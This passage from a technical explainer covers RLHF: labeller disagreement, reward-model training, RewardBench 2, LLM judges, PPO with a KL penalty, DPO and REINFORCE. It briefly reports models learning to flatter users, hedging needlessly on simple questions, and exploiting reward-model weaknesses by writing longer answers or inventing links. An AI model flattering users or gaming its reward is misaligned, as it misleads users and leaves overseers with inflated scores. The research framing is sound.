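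Lambert also lists formatting, the opening words of an answer, and agreement with the user's stated beliefs. Developers can count words and bullet points and adjust for them fairly easily. Agreement is much harder to adjust for, because raters may sincerely think the agreeable answer is better and few labelling guides anticipate the problem. Models trained on these rankings can learn to flatter users.

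A confident, polished style can also hide errors. Bai and colleagues told workers that "lying isn't helpful" and warned them in longer instructions that the model often invented websites. But workers often preferred answers with links that didn't work, which they could have checked with a click. In one test, a reward model trained on such choices also strongly preferred a detailed but wrong answer to a plain "I don't know". The detailed answer described US presidential elections and gave the number of electors as 270 instead of 538. Researchers had written both answers by hand, and the answers differed from the text the model had trained on, so the test is weaker evidence about the workers themselves.

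Instructions to labellers can overcorrect. OpenAI asked its labellers to reward humility about uncertain matters, and InstructGPT sometimes hedged on simple questions. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could accurately predict the result. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that labellers had rewarded hedging too much.

### Whose preferences are missing

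The preferences of OpenAI's researchers and customers shaped InstructGPT, as did those of the labellers. The researchers wrote the labellers' instructions and settled difficult cases in a shared chat room. Customers determined most of the subjects through the prompts they sent, and for much of the project OpenAI admitted customers from a waiting list that had started with its own employees. More than 96% of the data was in English. People who never used the product but might read its output had no say.

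Ouyang and colleagues divided their labellers into five groups to see whether the preferences carried over to other people. They trained reward models on four groups at a time and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the choices of people in their training groups 72.4% of the time and of people in the left-out group 69.6% of the time. This small drop shows that the models weren't just memorising individual tastes. But all the labellers were contractors who had passed the same screening, and the researchers didn't divide them by age, nationality or politics, so the result is very little evidence of whether, for example, a retired person would make the same choices.

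Even with a representative team, training on a single score for each reply will tend to favour the majority's preference. If 80% of people want a brief, practical reply to a message about a bereavement and 20% want a longer, gentler one, the model will probably learn to give everyone the brief one. Ouyang and colleagues suggest giving more weight to a minority's labels when a text particularly affects that group, or training models that can adapt to different groups. Both approaches require someone to decide which groups count. Kirk, Bean and colleagues (2023), in *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning*, surveyed 95 papers and concluded that it was still unclear how to collect feedback on subjective values without bias.

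### What instructions and checks can repair

Clear instructions help when labellers are unsure what the developer wants, but InstructGPT's labellers mostly understood the task. All 19 who answered a survey agreed that it was clear, yet the labellers still disagreed with each other on more than a quarter of comparisons.

Other checks test whether raters are paying attention. For *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two answers were. The researchers included some identical pairs, which an attentive rater should recognise, and later repeated other pairs in reverse order. No repeated rating moved by more than one point on a five-point scale. But different people's ratings of overall similarity were more than a point apart in about 22% of cases. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to come from stable differences between people, which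 attention checks would not remove.

Developers often check workers' labels against "golden" labels written by researchers. Bai and colleagues found this hard to apply to open conversations. Workers who raised difficult subjects often got lower agreement scores because the answers were harder to judge, so selecting for agreement would have penalised some of the most useful workers. Selecting this way can also remove workers who have good reason to prefer different answers from the researchers.

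Having three people label each pair reduces random error. If each independently picks the better answer 84% of the time, the majority is right about 93% of the time. To save money, OpenAI had only one person label most comparisons. But voting makes a shared bias worse. If each person has a 70% chance of preferring an answer with an invented link, the majority will prefer it 78% of the time. A program that tries to open the link would catch the problem every time.

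## Training a reward model on rankings

OpenAI trained InstructGPT's reward model on the labellers' rankings and did not use their scores from 1 to 7.

### One number instead of 50,257

At each token in a text, a language model computes a long list of numbers that summarises the text so far. According to Liu and colleagues, the list has 768 numbers in the smallest GPT-2 and 12,288 in the largest GPT-3. The last layer of an ordinary GPT-2 converts this list into 50,257 scores, one for each token in the vocabulary, and then into probabilities. To make a reward model, developers replace that layer with one that multiplies each number in the list by a weight and adds up the results to give a single score. For example, if the list were 0.5, −1 and 2, and the weights were 0.4, 0.3 and 0.6, the score would be 0.2 − 0.3 + 1.2 = 1.1.

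The new layer uses the list at the final token because only that list depends on the whole prompt and answer. Lambert makes the change in about a dozen lines of code in *Lecture 2*, part of a course on RLHF. Training then adjusts the entire network as well as the new weights, so the list comes to carry more information about the answer's quality.

### From choices to a loss

Nobody tells the network what number an answer should get. The data records only that a labeller preferred one answer to another, so developers need a formula that connects two scores to a choice. They use one that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each item has a positive strength, and the probability that A beats B is A's share of their combined strength:

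P(A beats B) = strength of A / (strength of A + strength of B)

An answer with a strength of 3 beats an answer with a strength of 1 three times in four. A network's output can be negative, so developers treat it as the logarithm of the strength. If the network gives the answers scores a and b, their strengths are exp(a) and exp(b):

P(A beats B) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b))

Dividing the top and bottom by exp(a) leaves only the difference between the scores:

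P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b))) = σ(a − b)

The symbol σ stands for the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, a lead of 2 gives 88%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%.

Zeng and colleagues reach the same formula by imagining a judge who perceives each answer's true score plus a fresh random error, then picks the answer that seems better. If the errors are independent and follow a standard Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on the high side, the judge picks A with probability σ(a − b). The formula therefore assumes that people often pick the worse answer when two answers are similar in quality, but rarely when they are very different. Lambert calls the formula "a useful approximation".

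Training looks for the network that makes the labellers' recorded choices as probable as possible. As with next-token training, the loss is the negative logarithm of a probability, in this case the probability of the labeller's choice:

loss = −log σ(r(x, preferred answer) − r(x, rejected answer))

Here r(x, y) is the score for answer y to prompt x. If the two scores are equal, the loss is 0.69. It falls to 0.13 when the preferred answer leads by 2, and rises to 2.13 when the rejected answer leads by 2.

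### Six pairs from four answers

A ranking of K responses contains K(K−1)/2 preference pairs, each with its own loss. Suppose a labeller ranks four explanations of the moon landing in the order A, B, C, D, and the reward model currently scores them 1.2, 0.7, 0.1 and −0.5.

| Pair | Difference in score | Probability of the labeller's choice | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.5 | 62% | 0.474 |
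| A over C | 1.1 | 75% | 0.287 |
| A over D | 1.7 | 85% | 0.168 |
| B over C | 0.6 | 65% | 0.437 |
| B over D | 1.2 | 77% | 0.263 |
| C over D | 0.6 | 65% | 0.437 |

The mean loss is about 0.345. The model ranks all six pairs correctly, but the loss is above zero because the model gives each correct choice a probability below 100%. The pair A and B contributes the most, about 23% of the total, because their scores are closest together.

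Each pair pushes the preferred answer's score up and the rejected answer's score down by the same amount, which is the probability the model gave to the wrong outcome. This probability is 0.38 for A and B but 0.15 for A and D. The average push over the six pairs is 0.130 up for A, 0.035 up for B, 0.042 down for C and 0.123 down for D. B rises because the comparisons with C and D together push it up more than the comparison with A pushes it down.

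If every labeller ranked the answers in the same order, training would keep widening the gaps between the answers' scores, but disagreement limits them. If 62% of labellers prefer A to B and 38% prefer B to A, the opposing effects on the scores balance when A's score is 0.5 higher than B's. The gap between two scores therefore comes to reflect how often people choose one answer over the other.

Another loss treats the ranking as a whole. The developers of Starling, an open chatbot, used the Plackett–Luce model, in which the labeller picks the best of the four answers, then the best of the remaining three, then the better of the last two. With the scores above, these picks have probabilities of 47%, 54% and 65%, so the full ranking has a probability of about 16%. A random ranking would match it one time in 24, or about 4%. With only two answers, the model is the same as Bradley–Terry.

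### How OpenAI trained InstructGPT's reward model

Ouyang and colleagues found that shuffling the pairs from all prompts together made the reward model overfit in a single pass through the data. Each answer in a ranking of nine appears in eight pairs, so training could update the model on the same text eight separate times, much as eight epochs would.

They therefore put all the pairs from one prompt into the same batch and averaged their losses. Each answer then affected only one update, and accuracy on held-out comparisons improved considerably. This also took less computation, because the network scored each answer once and reused the score in every pair that included it. Averaging also gave every prompt the same weight. Without it, a prompt with nine answers (36 pairs) would have counted six times as much as one with four (6 pairs). A batch held 64 prompts and up to 2,304 pairs.

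They trained for one epoch. More epochs quickly raised the loss on held-out comparisons, while changing the learning rate by up to 50% made little difference. One epoch became the usual advice, but it isn't a firm rule. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models from several base models and datasets, and eight of their eighteen best were trained for two epochs.

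OpenAI used one 6-billion-parameter reward model for policies of every size, including the one with 175 billion parameters. A 175-billion-parameter reward model could reach a lower loss on held-out comparisons, but its training was less stable. This instability was a problem because OpenAI also used the reward model as the starting point for another network in the reinforcement stage. That network predicts, partway through an answer, how much reward the answer will earn. The larger model would also have needed far more computing power, and in early experiments the smaller one produced equally good policies.

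Later evidence is more favourable to large reward models. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) compares reward models of several sizes for training a 7-billion-parameter policy. With a 7-billion-parameter reward model, the policy tended to raise its reward by writing longer answers. With a 72-billion-parameter one, answer length was much more stable, and accuracy on competition mathematics was around 3% higher. Coding results differed by less than 1%.

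The InstructGPT paper's main text describes the reward model as the SFT model without its last layer. According to the appendix, the final version instead started from a GPT-3 model fine-tuned on public datasets for tasks such as question answering. This choice was mostly for historical reasons, and Ouyang and colleagues got similar results from other starting points.

### About as accurate as another labeller

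In Ouyang and colleagues' five-group test, the reward model predicted a person's choice about as well as another labeller's choice would have. Its accuracy was 72.4% for training labellers and 69.6% for held-out ones, while two labellers agreed only 72.6% of the time.

A perfect reward model could do better than that. Under the simple model of disagreement used earlier, it would always pick the commonly preferred answer and match 84% of individual labels. On the same assumptions, a reward model with 72.4% accuracy picks the commonly preferred answer about 83% of the time, and one with 69.6% accuracy picks it about 79% of the time.

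A reward model's errors are more dangerous than a single labeller's, even if the model and the labeller are equally accurate. A reward model that overrates invented links will overrate them in every answer it scores, and the policy can learn to produce them.

### What a single score cannot represent

Adding 100 to all four scores in the example wouldn't change the differences between them, so every probability and loss would stay the same. The comparisons therefore can't determine the overall level of the scores. OpenAI set this level by convention, shifting the scores before reinforcement learning so that the labellers' demonstrations averaged 0. An answer that scores 0.8 is then 0.8 above the average demonstration.

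This shift fixes the average score but doesn't make scores comparable between prompts. Labellers only compare answers to the same prompt, so adding 5 to the score of every answer about cooking wouldn't change how well the reward model fits the data. A recipe that scores 3 isn't necessarily a better answer than a legal explanation that scores 1. This matters in a method Lambert describes, where developers generate several answers to each of many prompts, then fine-tune the policy on the highest-scoring ones. If they keep the top-scoring answers overall, instead of the best answer to each prompt, easy prompts may supply too many examples.

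When people or programs can mark answers right or wrong, developers can instead train an outcome reward model on individual answers rather than pairs. It outputs the probability that an answer is correct, which, unlike a score learned from rankings, is comparable across prompts. A process reward model similarly scores each step of the reasoning.

The gap between two scores is also a poor measure of how much better one answer is. If two answers are identical except for a spelling mistake, almost everyone will choose the correctly spelled one, and the reward model will learn a large gap. When Meta trained Llama 2, it tried to account for the strength of preferences by subtracting a margin from the gap in the loss, with a larger margin for stronger preferences. When the preferred answer leads by 1, the ordinary loss is 0.31, but a margin of 3 raises it to 2.13, so training pushes the scores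 much further apart. Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 because the improvements shrank as it scaled up.

#### Preferences that go round in a circle

A reward model's scores put answers in a single order, so they can't represent a person's choices when those form a cycle. For example, a labeller might prefer the shorter of two answers unless it has at least two more errors. Answer X has 300 words and no errors, Y has 200 words and one error, and Z has 100 words and two errors. The labeller prefers Y to X and Z to Y, but X to Z. To match these choices, Z's score would have to be higher than Y's, Y's higher than X's, and X's higher than Z's, which is impossible. The best fit gives all three answers the same score and each choice a probability of 50%, even though the labeller is completely predictable.

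RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* traces the case for a single score to a 1947 theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which shows that a single utility function can represent preferences that meet a few conditions. One condition is that the preferences not be circular. The lecture argues that human feedback meets essentially none of these conditions, since preferences drift during labelling, depend on how a question is framed, and have many dimensions. This is a good argument against treating the score as a true measure of value, but a weaker one against using a score at all, because a single score still predicts labellers' choices about as well as other labellers' choices do.

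#### People who disagree

Pooling labels from different people hides why they disagree. Suppose one prompt has two almost identical answers, and every labeller picks between them at random. For another prompt, a request for a condolence message, half the labellers always prefer the religious version and the other half always prefer the secular one. Both sets of labels split evenly, so the reward model learns to score the two answers to each prompt equally. The scores don't distinguish the first prompt, where either answer will do, from the second, where either answer will disappoint half the readers.

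Liu and colleagues describe a common partial remedy, which gives each labeller a reliability β and changes the probability that they choose the higher-scoring answer to σ(β × difference in score). When the difference is 1, a labeller with a β of 2 chooses that answer 88% of the time, and one with a β of 0.5 chooses it 62% of the time. Training can then rely less on careless labellers. But the method may also treat someone with unusual tastes as unreliable, and it assumes that a person who judges poems well judges code equally well.

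Other researchers let a labeller's reliability vary by subject, or give the reward model information about the labeller so that it can learn different scores for different people. Developers still have to choose whose scores to optimise the policy for.

### Testing reward models with RewardBench 2

Reward model accuracies reported by different developers are hard to compare, because each developer tests on different prompts and answers, judged by different labellers. A public benchmark gives every model the same test. Malik and colleagues built RewardBench 2 from 1,865 prompts, about 70% of which were previously unreleased requests from real users. Most prompts come with one good answer and three bad ones, and the reward model has to give the good answer the highest score, which random guessing would do 25% of the time.

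The benchmark covers factual accuracy, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and precise instructions such as "Answer without the letter u". Programs check whether answers follow the precise instructions, and two language models must assign the same label for factual accuracy. The choice of good answers therefore depends less on personal taste than labellers' rankings do.

Each prompt in a sixth group, called Ties, has several equally good answers. For example, "Name a color of the rainbow" has seven. The reward model should score all seven above every wrong answer, and their scores should differ less from each other than from the score of the highest-scoring wrong answer. If it scored "red" far above "green", reinforcement learning could teach the policy to always answer "red".

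Models scored about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench. The best model in the 2025 results, an 8-billion-parameter model from Skywork, averaged 84.1% but scored only 66.3% on precise instructions. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RewardBench 2* page lists results for 188 models and doesn't class the benchmark as saturated.

A reward model's performance depends heavily on its base model, and also on its preference data. On mathematics, Malik and colleagues' reward models based on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 beat ones based on Llama models ten times as large, probably because Qwen is strong at mathematics. One preference dataset helped most with safety and staying on topic, another helped most with factual accuracy, and combining them gave the best average score for every base model.

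### How well benchmark scores predict a policy's quality

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-N sampling, in which the policy writes N answers and the reward model picks one. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models choose among 16 answers from the SFT version of Tülu 3 8B, on tests of mathematics, coding, factual knowledge and other skills. A reward model's average score on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.87 with the quality of its choices, so the benchmark predicts best-of-N performance well.

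Benchmark scores were a much poorer guide to how well reward models worked in reinforcement learning. The researchers trained the same SFT model with PPO against 17 reward models. The SFT model averaged 54.1 on nine tests, and a version trained on preference pairs without a reward model averaged 60.3. Suitable reward models with benchmark scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies that averaged about as high as the preference-trained version. A very low benchmark score suggested that a reward model would produce a poor policy, but above a certain point, higher accuracy made almost no difference to the policy's results.

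Some high-scoring reward models barely helped. This happened when the reward model started from Llama 3.1 Instruct and the policy from Tülu 3, even though both descend from the same base model. Training the reward model and the policy on different kinds of prompts also hurt. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own model, rather than download the finished reward model.

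*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) offers a mathematical explanation for part of this. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but reinforcement learning also requires them to differ enough. Suppose three answers deserve first, second and third place. A reward model that scores them 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01 has perfect accuracy but gives a very weak training signal. One that scores them 2, 0 and 1 puts the second and third answers in the wrong order but strongly favours the best one. The researchers prove that when a policy's answers receive very similar scores, its true quality improves slowly, so a more accurate reward model can be less effective for training. The best reward model also depends on the policy. If a reward model mainly separates polite answers from rude ones, it will give similar scores to all the answers from a policy that is always polite, and so won't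 help that policy improve.

Other experiments also find a weak link between a reward model's benchmark score and the performance of the model trained with it. *Nemotron-Cascade* reports that higher scores on the original RewardBench did not always produce better chat results, and that a reward model's weaknesses mattered more. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among top reward models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce worse policies.

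Predicting how well a reward model will work in practice is even harder when users want different things. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) compares two rankings of reward models, one by benchmark accuracy and one by the results of using them for individual users. The two rankings matched more closely with its own benchmark than with two alternatives, but the rank correlation was still only 0.26 for best-of-N and 0.37 for PPO, where 1 would be a perfect match.

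### Reward models that write a judgement

A standard reward model outputs a number without reasons. Developers can instead prompt an ordinary language model to compare two answers, explain its assessment and end with a verdict in a format that a program can read. A model used this way is called a generative reward model, or LLM-as-a-judge. It can work without preference data, and writing out its reasoning lets it check a calculation before giving a verdict.

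Lambert says that these judges tend to score lower on benchmarks than trained reward models but are cheaper to set up, and that developers use them widely. Results on RewardBench 2 depend heavily on the task. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, acting as a judge, scored 89.8% on mathematics, compared with 77.6% for the leading Skywork model. On staying on topic, it scored 80.5%, compared with Skywork's 98.4%.

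A reward model that writes out its reasons doesn't necessarily give a useful reward. *R-Align* (2026) compares two generative reward models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, that performed similarly on three benchmarks. The researchers used each to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but only the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving. The other policy's average score across general, science, coding and instruction-following tests collapsed. A reward model can reach the right verdict for a bad reason, such as choosing a correct answer because it sounds more confident, and benchmark accuracy doesn't measure this. *R-Align* proposes assessing the reward model's reasoning as well as its verdict.

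A rubric sets the judge's criteria in advance. For the moon-landing request, a rubric might award two points for using words a six-year-old knows, two for explaining that people walked on the Moon, and one for stopping within five sentences. A four-sentence answer in simple words that never mentions anyone walking on the Moon would get three of the five points. Developers can see where it lost the other two, which they couldn't see from a single learned score. But this rubric has no criterion for dates, so an answer that puts the landing in 1996 could still get full marks.

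*Beyond Rubrics* (2026) sorts the failures of rubric-based judges on RewardBench 2 into several kinds of faulty rubric and a separate category for errors that a better rubric can't fix, such as a judge misreading an answer. The researchers also write guidance for the judge, called "evaluation skills", which they develop on 500 of the benchmark's cases and test on the remaining 1,263. They exclude the Ties subset because their judge has to name one best answer.

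## Reinforcement learning against the reward model

InstructGPT's policy wrote 256,000 answers in its reinforcement stage. The reward model scored them, and a program used the scores to adjust the policy.

### One answer, step by step

The program draws a customer's prompt at random, such as a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, and the policy writes one answer, which ends the exchange. The policy samples each token in proportion to its probability instead of always taking the most likely one, so it sometimes produces unusual wordings.

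Suppose the reward model scores the answer 0.8. The program calculates the KL penalty by comparing how likely the policy and the SFT model are to write the answer. If the answer has 50 tokens, and the policy gives each one a probability 10% higher than the SFT model does, the policy is 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117, times as likely to write this exact answer. The natural logarithm of 117 is about 4.8. Multiplying it by InstructGPT's penalty coefficient of 0.02 gives a penalty of about 0.1, which reduces the reward to about 0.7.

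Whether 0.7 is a good result depends on what the policy usually earns on this prompt. A separate network, the value model, predicts this amount. If it predicted 0.5, the answer did 0.2 better than expected, and this difference is the answer's advantage. The program makes the answer's tokens slightly more probable if the advantage is positive and slightly less probable if it is negative. Without the comparison, if a policy's answers all scored between 5 and 6, the program would try to make every answer more probable, including the worst ones.

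The penalty starts at zero because the policy starts as a copy of the SFT model. Later, an answer gets a small bonus if the policy is less likely to write it than the SFT model is. But the logarithm's average over the policy's own answers can't be negative. This average is the KL divergence between the two models, which gives the penalty its name.

### InstructGPT's full objective

Ouyang and colleagues trained the policy to maximise

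E[ r(x, y) − β · log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) ] + γ · E[ log π(z) ]

Here x is a customer's prompt, y is the policy's answer, π is the policy and π₀ is the SFT model. The reward r(x, y) pushes the policy towards answers that score well. The β term is the KL penalty. Liu and colleagues explain that without this penalty, the policy can drift far from the SFT model and exploit the reward model's weaknesses, which is how over-optimisation begins.

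The γ term is ordinary next-token training on passages z, drawn at random from GPT-3's original training data. OpenAI added it because its first reinforcement learning runs made the models worse at some public tests, such as reading comprehension. OpenAI used eight pretraining examples for every answer the policy wrote, or about two million in total. Each update added the PPO gradient to the pretraining gradient multiplied by γ, which was set to 27.8. The name InstructGPT normally refers to models trained with this term.

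Ouyang and colleagues also tried a stronger KL penalty as another way to hold their 1.3-billion-parameter policy near an earlier model, in this case the original GPT-3. Even with β at 2.0, a hundred times its usual value, the losses on public tests remained, and the reward fell sharply. A likely reason is that the penalty only compares the models on answers to customers' prompts. It does little to restrict directly how the policy handles a long news article followed by a quiz question, whereas pretraining text covers far more kinds of writing.

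### How PPO limits an update

Writing answers is slow, so PPO gets several updates out of each batch. InstructGPT's batches held 512 answers, which the program split at random into eight groups of 64, with an update after each group. By the second group, the policy is no longer quite the one that wrote the answers. PPO keeps track of the change with a ratio for every token:

ratio = token's probability now / its probability when the policy wrote it

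If the policy wrote "astronauts" with a probability of 0.20 and would now give it 0.23, the ratio is 1.15. PPO then maximises the smaller of two quantities:

ratio × advantage, and (ratio, kept between 0.8 and 1.2) × advantage

The limits of 0.8 and 1.2 come from InstructGPT's clipping setting of 0.2. If a token's advantage is 0.2, the objective is 0.23 at a ratio of 1.15, and raising the token's probability still increases it. At a ratio of 1.2, when the probability has risen from 0.2 to 0.24, the objective reaches 0.24. Raising the probability further doesn't increase the objective, so the token stops contributing to the update. A token with a negative advantage stops contributing once its probability has fallen to 0.16.

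Taking the smaller quantity also lets PPO correct mistakes. If an update meant for other tokens lowers the probability of "astronauts" to 0.14, the ratio is 0.7 and the unclipped quantity, also 0.14, is the smaller one, so its gradient still pushes the probability back up. Clipping removes the incentive to move a token's probability past the limit, but updates for other tokens can still push it past because all tokens share the same parameters.

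The clip also resets with each batch. If ten batches in a row each multiplied a token's probability by 1.2, the probability would end up 6.2 times as high. The KL penalty limits this accumulated drift because it always compares the policy with the same SFT model.

The value model's predictions also help assign credit within an answer, which receives only one score as a whole. The value model makes a new prediction after every token. Suppose its prediction rises from 0.5 to 0.65 when the policy compares the flight to a very long car journey, then drops to 0.4 when the policy starts on orbital mechanics. The tokens just before the rise can get credit, and those just before the drop can get blame. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that PPO combines these changes through a calculation called generalised advantage estimation. The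 value model learns alongside the policy from the gap between its predictions and the rewards that follow, and credit goes to the wrong tokens if it predicts badly.

OpenAI trained InstructGPT on 256,000 of its own answers, using 500 batches and 4,000 updates. There were about 31,000 different prompts, so the policy answered each one about eight times. OpenAI capped prompts and answers at roughly 1,000 tokens each. It also kept a running average of the policy's parameters, which smooths out the effect of any single batch.

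The procedure needs four networks: the policy, the SFT model, the reward model and the value model. For the largest InstructGPT, the policy and SFT model had 175 billion parameters each, and the reward and value models had 6 billion each, for a total of 362 billion. Using the same reward and value models for every policy size made it easier to compare the policies.

### The best policy under the KL penalty

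Without a penalty, the best policy would always write the single highest-scoring answer. With one, the best policy is a compromise between the scores and the SFT model's habits, and a short formula describes it exactly. Leave out the pretraining term and consider one prompt. The policy has to maximise this sum over all possible answers:

Σ π(y) · [ r(y) − β · log( π(y) / π₀(y) ) ]

The reward r(y) equals β · log exp(r(y)/β), so it can move inside the logarithm:

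−β · Σ π(y) · log( π(y) / [ π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) ] )

The products in square brackets usually don't add up to 1, so they aren't probabilities. Call their total Z. Dividing each one by Z gives a proper set of probabilities:

π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

In terms of π*, the quantity to maximise becomes

β · log Z − β · Σ π(y) · log( π(y) / π*(y) )

Z does not depend on the policy. The remaining sum is the KL divergence between π and π*, which is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise. The best policy is therefore π*, which multiplies the SFT model's probability for each answer by exp(reward/β) and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. Zeng and colleagues present the same formula as a model of human choice, where the penalty can represent a person's limited capacity to process information.

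A smaller β lets the rewards shift the SFT model's probabilities further. Suppose the SFT model writes one answer with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1, and their rewards are 0 and 1. When β is 0.5, the first answer keeps its weight of 0.9 because exp(0) is 1, and the second gets 0.1 × exp(2), or 0.74. Dividing by the total of 1.64 gives the second answer a probability of about 0.45. When β is 0.1, the second answer's weight is 0.1 × exp(10), or about 2,203, and its probability is over 0.999.

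InstructGPT set β to 0.02. At the optimum for that value, a reward lead of 0.1 multiplies an answer's odds over another by exp(5), or about 148, although the reward model's own formula implies that people would prefer that answer only 52.5% of the time. Training to this optimum would have turned slight preferences into near-certainties. Presumably 4,000 small updates left the policy well short of it, so the length of training, as well as the penalty, restrained the policy.

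The formula also implies that reinforcement learning under a strong penalty mostly reweights what the SFT model already writes. If the SFT model has a one-in-a-trillion chance of writing a brilliant answer, a reward lead of 1 with β at 0.5 raises its odds only about sevenfold, so the answer remains very unlikely.

The formula can't produce answers directly because Z is a sum over every possible answer, and there are too many to add up. PPO instead approaches π* by sampling.

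### From the optimal policy to DPO

In 2023 Rafailov and colleagues read the formula backwards. If a reward determines a best policy, then a policy also determines the reward for which it would be best. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β · log( π*(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) + β · log Z(x)

Z is still impossible to compute, but it is the same for every answer to a given prompt. Human comparisons depend only on the *difference* between two rewards, so it cancels. Putting the difference into the Bradley–Terry loss used for reward models, with y₊ for the preferred answer and y₋ for the rejected one, gives the loss for direct preference optimisation (DPO):

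loss = −log σ( β · log( π(y₊ | x) / π₀(y₊ | x) ) − β · log( π(y₋ | x) / π₀(y₋ | x) ) )

The two-answer example is consistent with these steps. With β at 0.5, the probability of the preferred second answer rose from 0.1 to 0.451, a factor of 4.51, and 0.5 × log 4.51 is 0.753. The probability of the first answer fell from 0.9 to 0.549, a factor of 0.61, and 0.5 × log 0.61 is −0.247. The difference is 1, the original gap in reward. A gap of 1 implies that 73% of labellers prefer the second answer. If they do, DPO with enough comparisons settles on the same probabilities as reinforcement learning would.

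DPO needs no reward model or value model, and the policy doesn't have to generate text during training. The process is close to supervised fine-tuning on preference pairs, with a frozen SFT model for comparison. This makes DPO much easier to set up and tune, and *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) describes it as a standard alternative for open-weight models.

### What fixed pairs leave out

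The DPO loss depends on the relative probability of the two answers in a pair, not on how likely either one is. If training halves the probability of the preferred answer and divides that of the rejected answer by ten, the loss falls even though both answers have become less likely. The lost probability goes to other answers, and the pairs don't show whether those are any good. If the policy starts inventing quotations from astronauts, and no answer in the pairs contains one, nothing in the data will discourage it. A reward model would at least score the invented quotation, though the score might be inaccurate.

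PPO also measures its KL penalty on answers the current policy generates, while DPO can only control the policy through answers in the dataset. Song and colleagues proved in 2024 that DPO therefore needs preference data that covers the possible answers more thoroughly. DPO also can't learn from unlabeled prompts, such as the 31,000 that InstructGPT's reinforcement learning stage used.

Developers can avoid much of this by repeating DPO in rounds. In each round, the updated policy writes new answers, a person or model labels them, and training continues on the new pairs. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) cites several studies in which this worked much better than a single round on fixed pairs. But the labels usually come from a reward model or a judging model, which brings back some of the components that DPO was supposed to remove.

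### REINFORCE and dropping the value model

A less drastic simplification of PPO removes only the value model. REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992, scales the update to an answer's token probabilities by the reward for the whole answer, usually after subtracting a baseline from that reward. The baseline can be the average reward of other answers to the same prompt.

Suppose the policy writes four explanations of the moon landing, which score 1.2, 0.7, 0.1 and −0.5 after the KL penalty. Each explanation's advantage is its score minus the average of the other three. The other three average 0.1 for the first explanation, so its advantage is 1.1. The advantages of the rest are 0.43, −0.37 and −1.17. The program makes the first two explanations more probable and the last two less probable, without predicting a reward. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), now common in training on mathematics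 and code, also compares answers within a group.

The drawback is coarser credit, because every token in an answer gets the same advantage. If a good explanation contains one wrong date, training reinforces the date along with the rest. With enough samples this tends to even out, because other answers will contain the right date and score higher, provided the reward model detects the error. Generating four answers to each prompt also takes longer than generating one.

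PPO is meant for problems where a single update can ruin a policy. A fine-tuned language model starts out competent, with most of its probability on a few sensible tokens at each step. Zeng and colleagues argue that updates calculated from different samples therefore vary too little to justify all of PPO's safeguards.

### PPO and DPO compared

In theory, PPO and DPO aim for the same policy. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) worked out what happens when a network is too limited to represent its target. They assumed unlimited comparisons and perfect training, and measured quality as true reward minus the KL penalty.

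| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy can represent the best policy** | RLHF and DPO are equal | DPO is at least as good |
| **Policy cannot** | RLHF is at least as good | Either can win |

When the reward model is capable but the policy is limited, reinforcement learning finds the best policy that the model can represent. DPO fits the limited policy directly to the comparisons, and the policy that fits them best isn't necessarily the one that earns the most reward. But a poor reward model loses information that DPO would have taken from the comparisons.

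The researchers tested this with the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, on a dataset of questions and answers about safety. They used an existing harmlessness model as the true reward. To weaken the policy, they froze the first half of its layers, and to weaken the reward model, they trained only its last block and its scoring layer. RLHF did better than DPO with the true reward and a weakened policy, but worse with a weakened reward model and a full policy. It also did worse when both were weakened, probably because the reward model was too poor. The DPO runs used fresh pairs throughout, so the comparison doesn't measure how much worse DPO does on fixed data. The models are also tiny by current standards, and no people judged the answers.

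Larger experiments by other groups fit the same pattern. Shi and colleagues cite Xu and colleagues, who found that PPO did better than DPO with a perfect reward signal, and Ivison and colleagues, who found that it could do so with a good reward model. Both studies used models with billions of parameters. In Rafailov and colleagues' original experiments, however, DPO beat PPO, which used a fairly weak reward model. Malik and colleagues found that PPO with suitable reward models only about matched the version of Tülu 3 trained directly on preference pairs.

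Shi and colleagues also give a reason to expect DPO to need more data than a separate reward model. They consider a reward that depends on only k of the d features a network computes. In an artificial two-token task with n comparisons, a reward model fitted by searching for those few features has an error at most proportional to k · log(d)/n, ignoring minor factors, while DPO's error can't shrink faster than d/n. They cite evidence that effective reward models use 4.2% to 7.5% of their features. For a network with 4,096 features, the formulas then put the reward model's error at roughly a third to two-thirds of DPO's, if the constants they leave out are similar. That reduction would be useful but modest, and the guarantee is weaker for search methods fast enough to use. In the GPT-2 experiments, which used 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, the separate reward model's advantage appeared as the data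 shrank.

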